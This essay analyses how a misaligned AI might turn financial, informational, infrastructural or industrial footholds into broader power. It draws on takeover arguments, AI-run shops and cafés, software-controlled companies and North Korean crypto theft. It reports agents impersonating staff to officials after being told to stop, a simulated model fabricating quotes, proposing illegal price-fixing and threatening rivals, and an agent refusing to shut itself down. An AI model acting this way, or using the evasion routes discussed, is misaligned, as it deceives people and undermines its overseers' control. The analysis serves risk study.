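# Financial, informational, infrastructural and industrial footholds for a misaligned AI compared

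## What a foothold is and how different kinds can be compared

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Researchers who worry about such systems expect many of them to seek power, because money, equipment and willing helpers are useful for almost any goal. An AI seeking power would start from a foothold, which is a resource or position in one field that it can use for its own ends. A foothold might be a funded account, an audience that trusts the AI, access to a railway's controls or free use of a laboratory. The main fields are finance, information, infrastructure (such as power grids and freight) and industry (including factories and laboratories).

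An AI that gained real power in one field might be able to use it to gain power in others. For example, money can buy a newspaper, and a newspaper can help to elect a mayor. The ability to stop trains is alarming, but it is hard to see what an AI could exchange it for. Power is contained if it stays within its field or if people take it back before it spreads. To extend its power beyond one field, an AI has to make a series of exchanges, or conversion steps, such as paying a supplier or winning a follower. Most of these steps need a human intermediary, a person or firm that must agree to the exchange or do some of the work.

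### Between seeking power and keeping it

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) places the question within a six-premise argument about the years up to 2070: (1) it will become affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that do not seek power will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by causing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them; (5) some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would drastically reduce what human civilisation could become.

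Footholds matter between the point where a misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage and the point where humans permanently lose control. A trillion dollars was about one per cent of world economic output in 2021, so damage on that scale would be serious but far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith put the chance of the whole chain of events at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. He does not assume that the later steps follow from the earlier ones, and he calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial".

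The obstacle for a misaligned AI is correction, in which people notice that a system is gaining power in ways nobody intended and stop it. This can be easy, as when a laboratory sees its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down, but it is harder once an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, in failures of growing severity, and that humans will nonetheless contain and correct them. A frightening incident can also change the conditions for the next one by prompting recalls, new laws, international agreements and even bans that would have seemed out of the question before. He points to nuclear accidents, which contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

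Carlsmith also describes how correction could fail. AI might improve so fast that nobody has time to learn from the early failures. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so that cautious developers, and anyone relying on safe AI for defence, fall behind reckless developers. A misaligned AI might behave well long after its release because an open attempt to take power is not yet worth the risk, and make one only after other systems have thrown society into disorder. People might also be unable to dislodge an AI without sacrificing more than they are willing to, and settle for confining it to one domain. Carlsmith doubts that such a settlement would last, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to expand, and its continued presence would keep giving it chances to do so.

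These are informed judgements about situations that he concedes are difficult to analyse in any detail. He doesn't settle which footholds people could take back in time. But he does name the mechanisms by which an AI might gain power, and several of them fall into the four fields.

| Field | Mechanism on Carlsmith's list | What the AI might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Financial resources | Money from sales, investment or theft; sway over a wealthy person or firm |
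| Information | Social influence | A hand in political debate, lobbying or the choice of candidates |
| Infrastructure | Automated infrastructure: grids, vehicles | Access to control systems |
| Industry | Automated infrastructure: factories, laboratories; technology development | The power to decide what a plant makes or which experiments a laboratory runs |

Human labour, also on the list, spans the fields. An AI could obtain it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats, so labour is mostly something an AI would use a foothold to get. Capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking and coordination between copies are abilities that help an AI gain or hide a foothold. This comparison excludes the remaining entries, computing power and weapons, because each raises large questions of its own.

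### Why power does not travel like money

Political scientists have argued for decades over a similar question about states: whether one kind of strength, especially military strength, brings other kinds of influence. They call the ease of such exchanges fungibility, which more plainly means convertibility. In *Power analysis*, Stefano Guzzini (2010) explains that a good is fungible when another of its kind can freely replace it without loss of value, and gives banknotes and currencies as the prime examples.

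David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) examines why states that look strong keep losing to states that look weak, as the United States had just done in Vietnam. Baldwin, a political scientist, called this the paradox of unrealized power. One explanation is that the strong state had the means to win but lacked the skill or will to use them well. Baldwin preferred the explanation that observers had misjudged the state's power by counting its tanks, bombs and money without asking what they were for, as if judging a poker hand by the rules of bridge.

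His remedy was to insist that power always has a scope, the matters it affects, and a domain, the actors it affects. A later chapter by Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, illustrates both terms. Japan may have more influence in economic matters than in military ones, and the reverse may be true of North Korea, which is a difference of scope. Russia influences fewer countries than the Soviet Union did, which is a difference of domain. Baldwin adds weight, the probability that an attempt to influence succeeds, and cost, both to the party exerting influence and to the party giving way.

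Because a resource's usefulness depends on scope and domain, it can win one contest and be useless in the next. Baldwin observes that aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack yet be no help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea captured in 1968. A resource can also harm its owner. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose.

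Economic resources are different because they can be exchanged through money. The owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory. A state that can deter nuclear attack has no comparable way to convert that ability into leadership of the Third World, because political resources have no common currency. Baldwin expects some resources, such as money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises, to be useful in many situations, and others, such as hula hoops, in few. But in his view, no political resource comes close to being as convertible as money is in a market. Even money is less convertible when its owner wants obedience or votes instead of goods.

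If Baldwin is right, a financial foothold should be useful for the widest range of purposes, and control of a power grid, which mainly confers the ability to cut off electricity, should be useful for few. An information foothold is harder to place because the "information" Baldwin ranks so high is useful knowledge, and an audience is a different asset. Only actual cases can show whether an audience will do more than listen.

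Robert Art took the other side in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), arguing that force is central to statecraft and has uses well outside war. A state that relies on a stronger neighbour's army for its safety, for example, has a reason to give way to that neighbour over trade. Baldwin also attributes to Art the claim that power becomes more fungible the more of it a state has, and rejects it. He replies that a rich person can buy more than a poor person, but each of the rich person's dollars is no more fungible. They continued the dispute in 1999, Baldwin with *Force, fungibility, and influence* and Art with a rejoinder, *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

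Baldwin has the stronger argument on the narrow point, since convertibility concerns what a given amount can be exchanged for. Size still matters because an AI with a very large foothold can attempt more conversion steps and survive more refusals, even if each dollar or follower brings it no more than it would bring anyone else.

According to Guzzini, Art also argues that state leaders sometimes form a rough sense of one another's strength even without a clean measure. Guzzini replies that such estimates work only as long as the parties agree on them. This matters for AI because a foothold's value in exchange depends partly on whether other people are willing to deal with its holder. A supplier who would take an anonymous customer's money might refuse it on learning that the customer was a runaway AI.

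The explanation that Baldwin set aside, bad use of good means, deserves more consideration here than it got in his own field. Guzzini objects that it can excuse any defeat, because the analyst can always say that the loser lacked the will to win. Similarly, whenever an AI fails to turn a foothold into anything, an analyst can say that a cleverer AI would have succeeded. Sometimes that will be true, since AI systems become more skilful from one year to the next. A failure is therefore weak evidence about a better AI if the holder blundered, but stronger evidence if nobody wanted what the holder had to offer, because greater skill would then have helped much less.

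### Whether people lose what an AI gains

A foothold could spread a long way without anyone losing anything. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates the claim that AI systems will gain great power from the claim that humans will lose theirs. The usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern power-to, the capacity to do things, which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can also do more than before. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate, and in that case one side's gain does entail the other's loss. Showing that an AI would gain power-to is therefore not enough to show that it would subject humans to its power.

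An AI might take resources that people need, or use what it has to gain control over them. Besides domination, Bales considers incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. He finds that the radical versions of these outcomes require extremely strong AI power and much else. The AI's goals would have to be so large in scale and reach so far into the future that no amount of resources was ever enough, because an AI with a modest goal would have little reason to run a civilisation.

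Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade, and Bales doubts that it always would. People under attack retaliate, with the help of whatever AI systems they still control, and an AI might get the same work out of them by paying wages. Control over human labour would also be useful only to an AI that could overpower people but still needed their work or feared their interference. Bales grants that an insatiable AI could ruin people just by taking the resources they live on. He accepts that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if all the assumptions hold, but he regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative.

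His distinction helps clarify what broad influence would be. An AI that earns a fortune and pays its bills has acquired power-to, but it would have broad influence over society only if it could also decide matters for large numbers of people who never chose to deal with it.

### Scarcity, defensibility and convertibility

One could try to rank footholds by what each makes possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a formal way to do this, treating power as the ability to influence outcomes. In the simplest version, position A gives an agent at least as much power as position B if every lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) open to the agent from B is also open from A. This definition would leave most real footholds unranked. For example, a bank account and the controls of a railway each make possible some things that the other does not, so neither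 would rank above the other.

It is tempting to think that an extra foothold can at least do no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a result of this kind and states its limits. Let $\Pi_1$ be the plans open to an agent now and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that includes them all. Then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where $V$ is the expected value of a plan by the agent's own lights. In words, more options cannot lower the best result the agent can expect. The result holds only if the old options stay available, keep their value and cost nothing extra. Footholds often break that condition. A stolen fortune brings investigators, who may take an interest in everything else the thief is doing. This is the mayoral candidate's bomb again, an asset that turns into a liability.

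Since no single scale will do, it is more useful to put a few separate questions to each case.

Scarcity is how few others hold the same resource or could soon supply it, and how hard it is for those affected to find a substitute. The owner of the only ferry to an island can set a high price until the islanders build a bridge, whereas the owner of one taxi in a city has too many competitors to do so. A rare resource gives its holder no power if nobody has a use for it. Baldwin notes that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century for this reason.

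Defensibility is how long the holder can keep the foothold once people notice and try to take it back. It depends on who can remove the holder and what they would lose by doing so. A bank account is hard to defend, for example, because the bank can freeze it with a few keystrokes. Secrecy delays attempts at removal but doesn't determine whether they succeed. Dependence is a better protection, and it doesn't require the AI to resist. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train their staff to work with it, until removing it would be highly disruptive. The AI might then keep its position because the people able to remove it are unwilling to accept the disruption.

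Convertibility is how readily the holder can exchange a foothold for power in another field. It depends on what people outside the field would give for the foothold and whose consent the exchange requires. Cash is more convertible than a blocked railway line, for example, because the holder can use it to pay a lawyer or a lorry driver.

A foothold can do well on one of these tests at the expense of another. An AI with secret access to a power grid gains nothing from it until it makes a demand. Making the demand reveals the intrusion to the grid's operators, who then try to take the access back. By contrast, an AI could spend honest earnings quietly for years, but such earnings are not scarce, and customers can go elsewhere. Power in one field may also reinforce power in another, and examining one foothold at a time would miss this.

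Long chains of exchanges are also fragile. Suppose that an AI needs five conversion steps to get from a foothold to broad influence, and that each has an 80% chance of success. The whole chain then has about a 33% chance of success (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming that the steps are independent and the AI gets only one attempt at each. Its chances are better if it can fail unnoticed and try again, and worse if its first failure alerts the police.

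### What human cases can and cannot show

AI systems have so far held few footholds of any size, but criminals, firms and governments have held many, and the outcomes are often on record. These cases are good evidence about AI to the extent that the outcome depended on how other parties responded, such as a bank freezing the money, customers finding another supplier, or voters not reacting. Those parties would have much the same options if an AI held the foothold. The AI itself would differ from past holders, in some ways that would help it and others that would hinder it.

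An AI can copy itself, so deleting one copy may leave others running, whereas an arrest usually ends a thief's career. Carlsmith mentions the extreme case in which people could not destroy every copy without shutting down the internet. He adds that copies might share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. Human cases may therefore understate how hard it would be to get rid of a misaligned AI. Taking away its foothold may be no harder than taking away a human's, though, because a bank can freeze an account no matter how many copies have the password.

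An AI's speed may be less of an advantage than hardware comparisons suggest. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Carlsmith compares neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, with computer chips that run at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of roughly ten million. This ratio compares components and does not measure how fast a whole system gets things done. An AI that plans a business in a minute still has to wait for deliveries. The advantage should be largest in work that consists of messages and code, and much smaller where experiments or construction limit the pace.

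An AI has a weaker legal position than almost any human rival. Corporations can hold assets, make contracts, sue, and outlive their members, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount. They want policymakers to treat some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises, but they stop short of attributing personhood to them. Without legal standing, an AI needs a human intermediary to own its account or sign its lease, and it cannot sue if that person steals the money. Unlike a human, an AI also runs on hardware that belongs to someone else, who can switch it off. It has to rent, buy or steal the hardware it needs, and making it is harder still, since a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars.

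Finally, the record is biased towards attempts that were contained, because it includes only those that somebody noticed, and clumsy attempts are the easiest to notice. Carlsmith expects this bias to grow with AI, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would detect and will make fewer of them. If a series of thefts and intrusions all ended in recovery, that would be reassuring about systems of the same ability, but less so about their successors.

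## Earning money: shops and cafés run by AI agents

An AI that needed capital could try to earn it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has spent about two years testing how well AI agents can do this. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions such as sending emails and placing orders. According to *What happens when AI runs a store* (Sources), the company's main business is testing the safety of new models for the leading AI laboratories before release. It is interested in shops because it wants to know when AI systems will be able to gather resources in the real world on their own, since a misaligned one could spend its earnings on other goals (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). Nobody has suggested that the shopkeeping agents had such goals, so the trials are mainly evidence of how well an AI can earn money and whose help it needs.

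### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first real shop was in the San Francisco lunchroom of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The experiment, Project Vend, began in 2025 with an agent called Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the agent's instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking a vending machine with popular products from wholesalers. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

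The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 over the roughly one month of trading covered by Anthropic's first report. According to Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), staff had earlier goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

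For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks at a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

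A second agent, named Seymour Cash and appointed chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The sums were small throughout. In one message, the agent reported revenue of $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

Both agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

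Even so, technews reports that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted humans could do much better, in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026) for *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. But the business was easy to run, because the customers worked in the building and people from Andon Labs and Anthropic stocked the shelves.

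### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist (2026).

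*KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer, September 2026) reports the results after about four months. Luna had sold about 800 products for about $25,000. Running the AI had cost about $26,000, more than the shop's total revenue, and just under $62,000 of the original budget remained.

The true loss is probably larger than the $38,000 missing from the budget. *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, from The Hustle, puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months. Luna could have spent at most $63,000, which is the missing $38,000 plus $25,000 of sales. Rent and computing would have taken $56,000 of that, leaving $7,000 for the stock, the mural and four months of wages. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some of the shop's costs from outside the budget.

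The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona had similar powers and a smaller budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it forgot to order bread. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limited amount of text the model could consider at once, which meant that old orders dropped out of view and Mona bought the same things again.

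By 12 May, the café run by Andon Labs's AI agent, Mona, had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, though part of that went on setting up. These figures do not fit the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

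### Who stood between the agents and their purposes

Petersson's description of these businesses as having no human decision-makers is roughly true of stock and prices, but every agent depended on people and firms that could have refused to cooperate.

| What the agent needed | Office shop | San Francisco shop | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic provided the space | Andon Labs signed a three-year lease | Andon Labs signed the lease |
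| Money | A person approved each purchase | Andon Labs supplied the budget and card | Andon Labs supplied the budget |
| Physical work | Andon Labs and Anthropic staff | Workers whom Andon Labs employs | Workers whom Andon Labs employs |
| Computing | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google |

Andon Labs chose to be the legal employer so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. This mattered in August 2026, when Luna made what the company believes was the first decision by an AI boss to dismiss a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit.

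Accounts differ on who then dismissed the worker. Stan reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and Pirate Wires (2026) agrees that Luna left the conversation to a human. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Luna itself told the worker. The first version seems more likely, because Pirate Wires drew on the company's own account and spoke to a colleague of the dismissed worker. In both versions, Luna needed prompting from the firm that owned the shop.

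Luna had little control over its staff before that. It told the same worker not to buy snacks with the company card, and the worker did so anyway. It told employees not to use price tags, so that customers would ask for each price by telephone, but they put up tags anyway. One employee described the boss to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". Paying these people brought them into the shop but did not make them obey, a small-scale example of Baldwin's point about money.

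The agents had more trouble dealing with officials than with suppliers. After four months, Luna still had no permit for the shop's awning and sign. PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster, and that it did so again under another name after being told to stop. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection, but Andon Labs was the employer.

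Andon Labs could end any of these ventures in an afternoon by cancelling the card. A bank could also end them by closing Andon Labs' account, and Anthropic or Google could do so by withdrawing the model. When a journalist at *Fortune* asked another of the company's agents, Vendo, to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused. That was probably the right response, as it would be for a shopkeeper asked the same by a customer, but Vendo's operators could still switch it off without its consent.

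### Simulated profits and real losses

AI agents do much better in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending machine business for a year. Over tens of thousands of steps, the model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with simulated suppliers. In late 2024, models could barely carry out these actions in sequence, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline, and later models have kept breaking the record.

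In tests that Andon Labs published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 earned more than any previous model. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that it did so partly by cheating. Opus 5 invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers, refused customers their refunds and proposed fixing prices with competing models after noting that this was illegal. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined, Opus 5 tried threats and bribes. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke one.

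Andon Labs links this conduct to training in business skills and in resisting adversaries. Anthropic had dropped that training for an earlier model, which then earned less. If Andon Labs is right, some of the eagerness to please that held Claudius back results from training choices that developers can reverse. But a one-year simulation may overstate the profits from cheating, because real suppliers talk to each other and real price-fixers risk prosecution.

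The strongest evidence of the gap comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and run them with real money. In early December 2026 it listed 15 businesses, all losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten had sold nothing. Some, such as Santa Picked Up, are plainly seasonal and may be only weeks old, so these are early results. Still, the benchmark tests whether models can find customers, whereas the vending simulation provides them.

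Whether stronger models would make similar losses depends on what caused these. Blunders, such as an agent forgetting its own orders, tend to disappear with better models and procedures, as they largely did in the office shop. Petersson finds that agents do best in simple businesses, and expects AI to be able to run something like Walmart in about two years. A shortage of customers is harder to fix. Luna's sales would not have covered four months' rent even if its stock, staff and computing had been free, and a competent human may not have made money selling candles and books on those terms either. SFist reports that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. Without a similar human-run shop for comparison, the losses are weak evidence that AI can't trade, and they better support the conclusion that even a capable trader needs customers who want its goods.

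### Whether software could control a company

The agents needed Andon Labs partly because they had no legal standing of their own. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that existing company law may offer a way round this through the limited liability company, or LLC, which the law treats as a person. An LLC's owners, called members, govern it through an operating agreement, and the law gives them great freedom in setting its terms.

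In Bayern's route, a person founds an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a particular piece of software determines, and then resigns. If the company survives without members, the software controls how the company uses its assets, though the software itself still owns nothing.

The last step is difficult because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for some period (90 days in a model act that many states have adopted). Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. In a variant of the scheme, two companies own each other, so neither ever lacks a member.

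Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and treated the possibility as a serious danger. American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, wherever it does business, so one permissive state or country would be enough. Governments also compete for registration fees, which gives them a reason not to be the first to tighten their rules. LoPucki feared that criminals would use such companies, since nobody can imprison software and it would be bound only by the limits its creator chose, however unscrupulous that creator was.

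In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. A grace period makes sense for keeping a firm alive while a dead owner's heirs find a successor, but a judge might well refuse to let a company use it to go without an owner permanently. No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company controlled by software. Even a valid one would need people, because an LLC must keep a registered agent to receive legal papers, and since 2018 American banks have had to identify a person with significant control over a company that opens an account. A founder could lend their name for this purpose, but the bank would then have a person to contact.

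Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, filed for the 2026 session, would do the same. A law that only denies AI personhood leaves Bayern's route open, because the legal person in his scheme is the company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or financial accounts and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their true owners to the government, which makes it easier to hide the person or AI behind a company.

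An AI may have little need for these legal devices. A human owner who signs whatever the agent recommends would give it nearly as much control without raising a new legal question for a court.

### How far lawful money would carry an AI

Lawfully earned money is the easiest foothold to exchange for other things, as Baldwin's account would predict. With a card and a budget, Luna and Mona obtained stock, a mural, baristas and electricity from people who had no interest in AI research. An AI could also use money to hire the people it would need for physical work if it had no machinery of its own.

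Money earned from a shop does badly on scarcity, because other people have far more money and nobody has to trade with one particular shop. Luna buys much of its stock from Amazon, where its customers can shop too. An AI could run thousands of shops by copying itself, but it would still need customers and money for rent.

Growth from a small start is also slow. If an agent reinvests everything and earns a yearly return $r$, the time it takes to turn $W_0$ into $W$ is

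$$t = \frac{\ln(W/W_0)}{\ln(1+r)}.$$

Luna's $100,000 would grow to a billion dollars in about 50 years at 20% a year, or in about 13 years if it doubled every year. A modern chip factory costs more than a billion dollars. Outside investors could speed this up, but they would want a say in how the agent spent their money. Theft is much faster, which is one reason to treat stolen funds separately.

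It is less clear how well an AI could defend this foothold. An account is easy to freeze, but the owners of a profitable agent might not want to freeze it because they gain from it. Investors already hope to own such agents. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI, another start-up, plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let its AI run much of it. Andon Labs is opening its platform, Pion, to outside users, who will be able to give long-running agents access to email, telephones and bank accounts. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the company advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human oversight provides a mirage. It admits that many unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

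Once a business has customers, it may survive even if it breaks the law. Novak gives the example of Uber, which ran what amounted to an illegal taxi service and grew so quickly that cities came to accept it. If an AI-run firm had millions of satisfied users, its customers and owners might be similarly tolerant.

That patience protects the business more than the AI's private goals. The profits belong to the owners, and an agent that diverted them would give the people who had protected it a strong reason to shut it down. To avoid that, it would have to disguise the spending as a business cost. Human embezzlers sometimes manage this for years when owners neglect the accounts, and an agent with access to the books, such as Luna, would be well placed to try.

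## Stealing money: cryptocurrency theft and what the thief can buy

Theft would spare an AI the slow work of finding customers and reinvesting profits. The most useful precedent is the government of North Korea. International sanctions largely shut it out of ordinary banking, so, like a misaligned AI, it can't simply open an account and buy what it wants. On about 21 February 2025, hackers took roughly $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange for cryptocurrencies, which are digital coins whose transfers are recorded on a public ledger called a blockchain. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) named North Korea as the thief and asked exchanges and similar firms to refuse any transaction involving the stolen coins.

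### What became of the Bybit money

Because the ledger is public, investigators can watch stolen coins move between addresses. They usually can't recover the coins unless the coins reach a firm that is able and willing to freeze them. Meanwhile, the thieves swap the coins for others and try to make the funds untraceable.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals. By 4 March, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the thieves had converted 83% of the stolen ether, a cryptocurrency, into bitcoin. Investigators could still trace 77% of the money and had lost track of 20%, while firms had frozen 3%. By 21 April, ForkLog reported, the traceable share had fallen to 69%, the lost share had risen to 28%, and 4% was frozen.

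The money stolen from Bybit became harder to trace over time. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* cites a Bybit website that listed more than $868 million as no longer traceable. The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* reports that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion in under six months, and that over 80% of the total disappeared through Chinese money launderers and decentralised trading platforms.

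Bybit (2026) announced in August, almost 18 months after the theft, that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and other firms were holding another $30.5 million, together about 5% of what it lost. Bybit also sued North Korea and won a court order freezing the stolen assets it had identified. The order covers "John Doe" defendants, unknown people or entities that hold or move the money, so an AI could not count on anonymity to protect it from such an order.

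### Why firms froze much more after the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed the North Korean group behind the Bybit theft (Condon 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*). TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reports in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. It counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, totalling $12.8 billion, of which $7.4 billion was stolen in 2026.

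| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Date of theft | February 2025 | October 2026 |
| Amount taken | About $1.5 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| Frozen, seized or returned | About $79 million | More than $2.9 billion |
| Share of the amount taken | About 5% | About 46% |
| Time since the theft | Almost 18 months | Under four weeks |

The Binance figure comes from the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). Much of the difference between the two cases probably comes from what the thieves held. The Bybit thieves took ether, which no company issues or can cancel. Part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, which a company issues and keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and can freeze wherever they go. The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the American government is seeking permanent ownership of $1.15 billion in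 one such coin, USDC, to return the money to Binance.

Speed mattered too. TRM Labs had counted nearly $2.7 billion in frozen funds by the day after the theft. If the Justice Department's later total covers the same money, the next three weeks added only about $200 million. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins with no issuer, more than they had taken from Bybit. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes them spending days on thousands of seemingly automated transactions to hide where the coins came from. Laundering on this scale can take months, so the outcome is not yet known.

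### From holding coins to receiving goods

A thief who has kept the coins still has to find someone who will accept them for something useful. If the thief wants copper, a mining company will probably want payment through a bank, and the bank will ask where the money came from. The thief therefore needs a trader to exchange the coins for ordinary money, an account in somebody's name to receive it, a company to place the order, and a delivery address. Anyone who provides these could refuse, keep the money or talk to the police.

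The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) is the fullest official account of how North Korea manages this. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed the team to report on breaches of UN sanctions. The team finds that North Korea relies on its own citizens abroad and on foreign helpers in countries such as China, Russia, Cambodia and Argentina. Traders in China turn much of the cryptocurrency into cash or bank deposits, and at least 15 Chinese banks have handled money from the thefts or from North Koreans doing remote computer work under false identities.

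The team says the proceeds help pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. North Korean officials have also used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which goes into munitions. The team's members are all governments that oppose North Korea's weapons programme, and much of their evidence is unpublished intelligence, but they say they checked it against several sources. The team does not trace coins from Bybit to a particular missile, which may be impossible because stolen money can also free other state funds for weapons.

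The stablecoins used in these deals suit sellers because their value is fairly steady, but their issuers can freeze them. A thief who holds ether or bitcoin avoids that risk, but may need a trader to exchange the coins before most sellers will deal.

Helpers also attract investigators' attention. Bybit says German authorities closed an exchange that the launderers allegedly used, and that German and Swiss authorities later disrupted another service. Investigators who can't reach the thief can still arrest a trader or close a platform, and each purchase adds people they could question.

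### How much AI agents could steal

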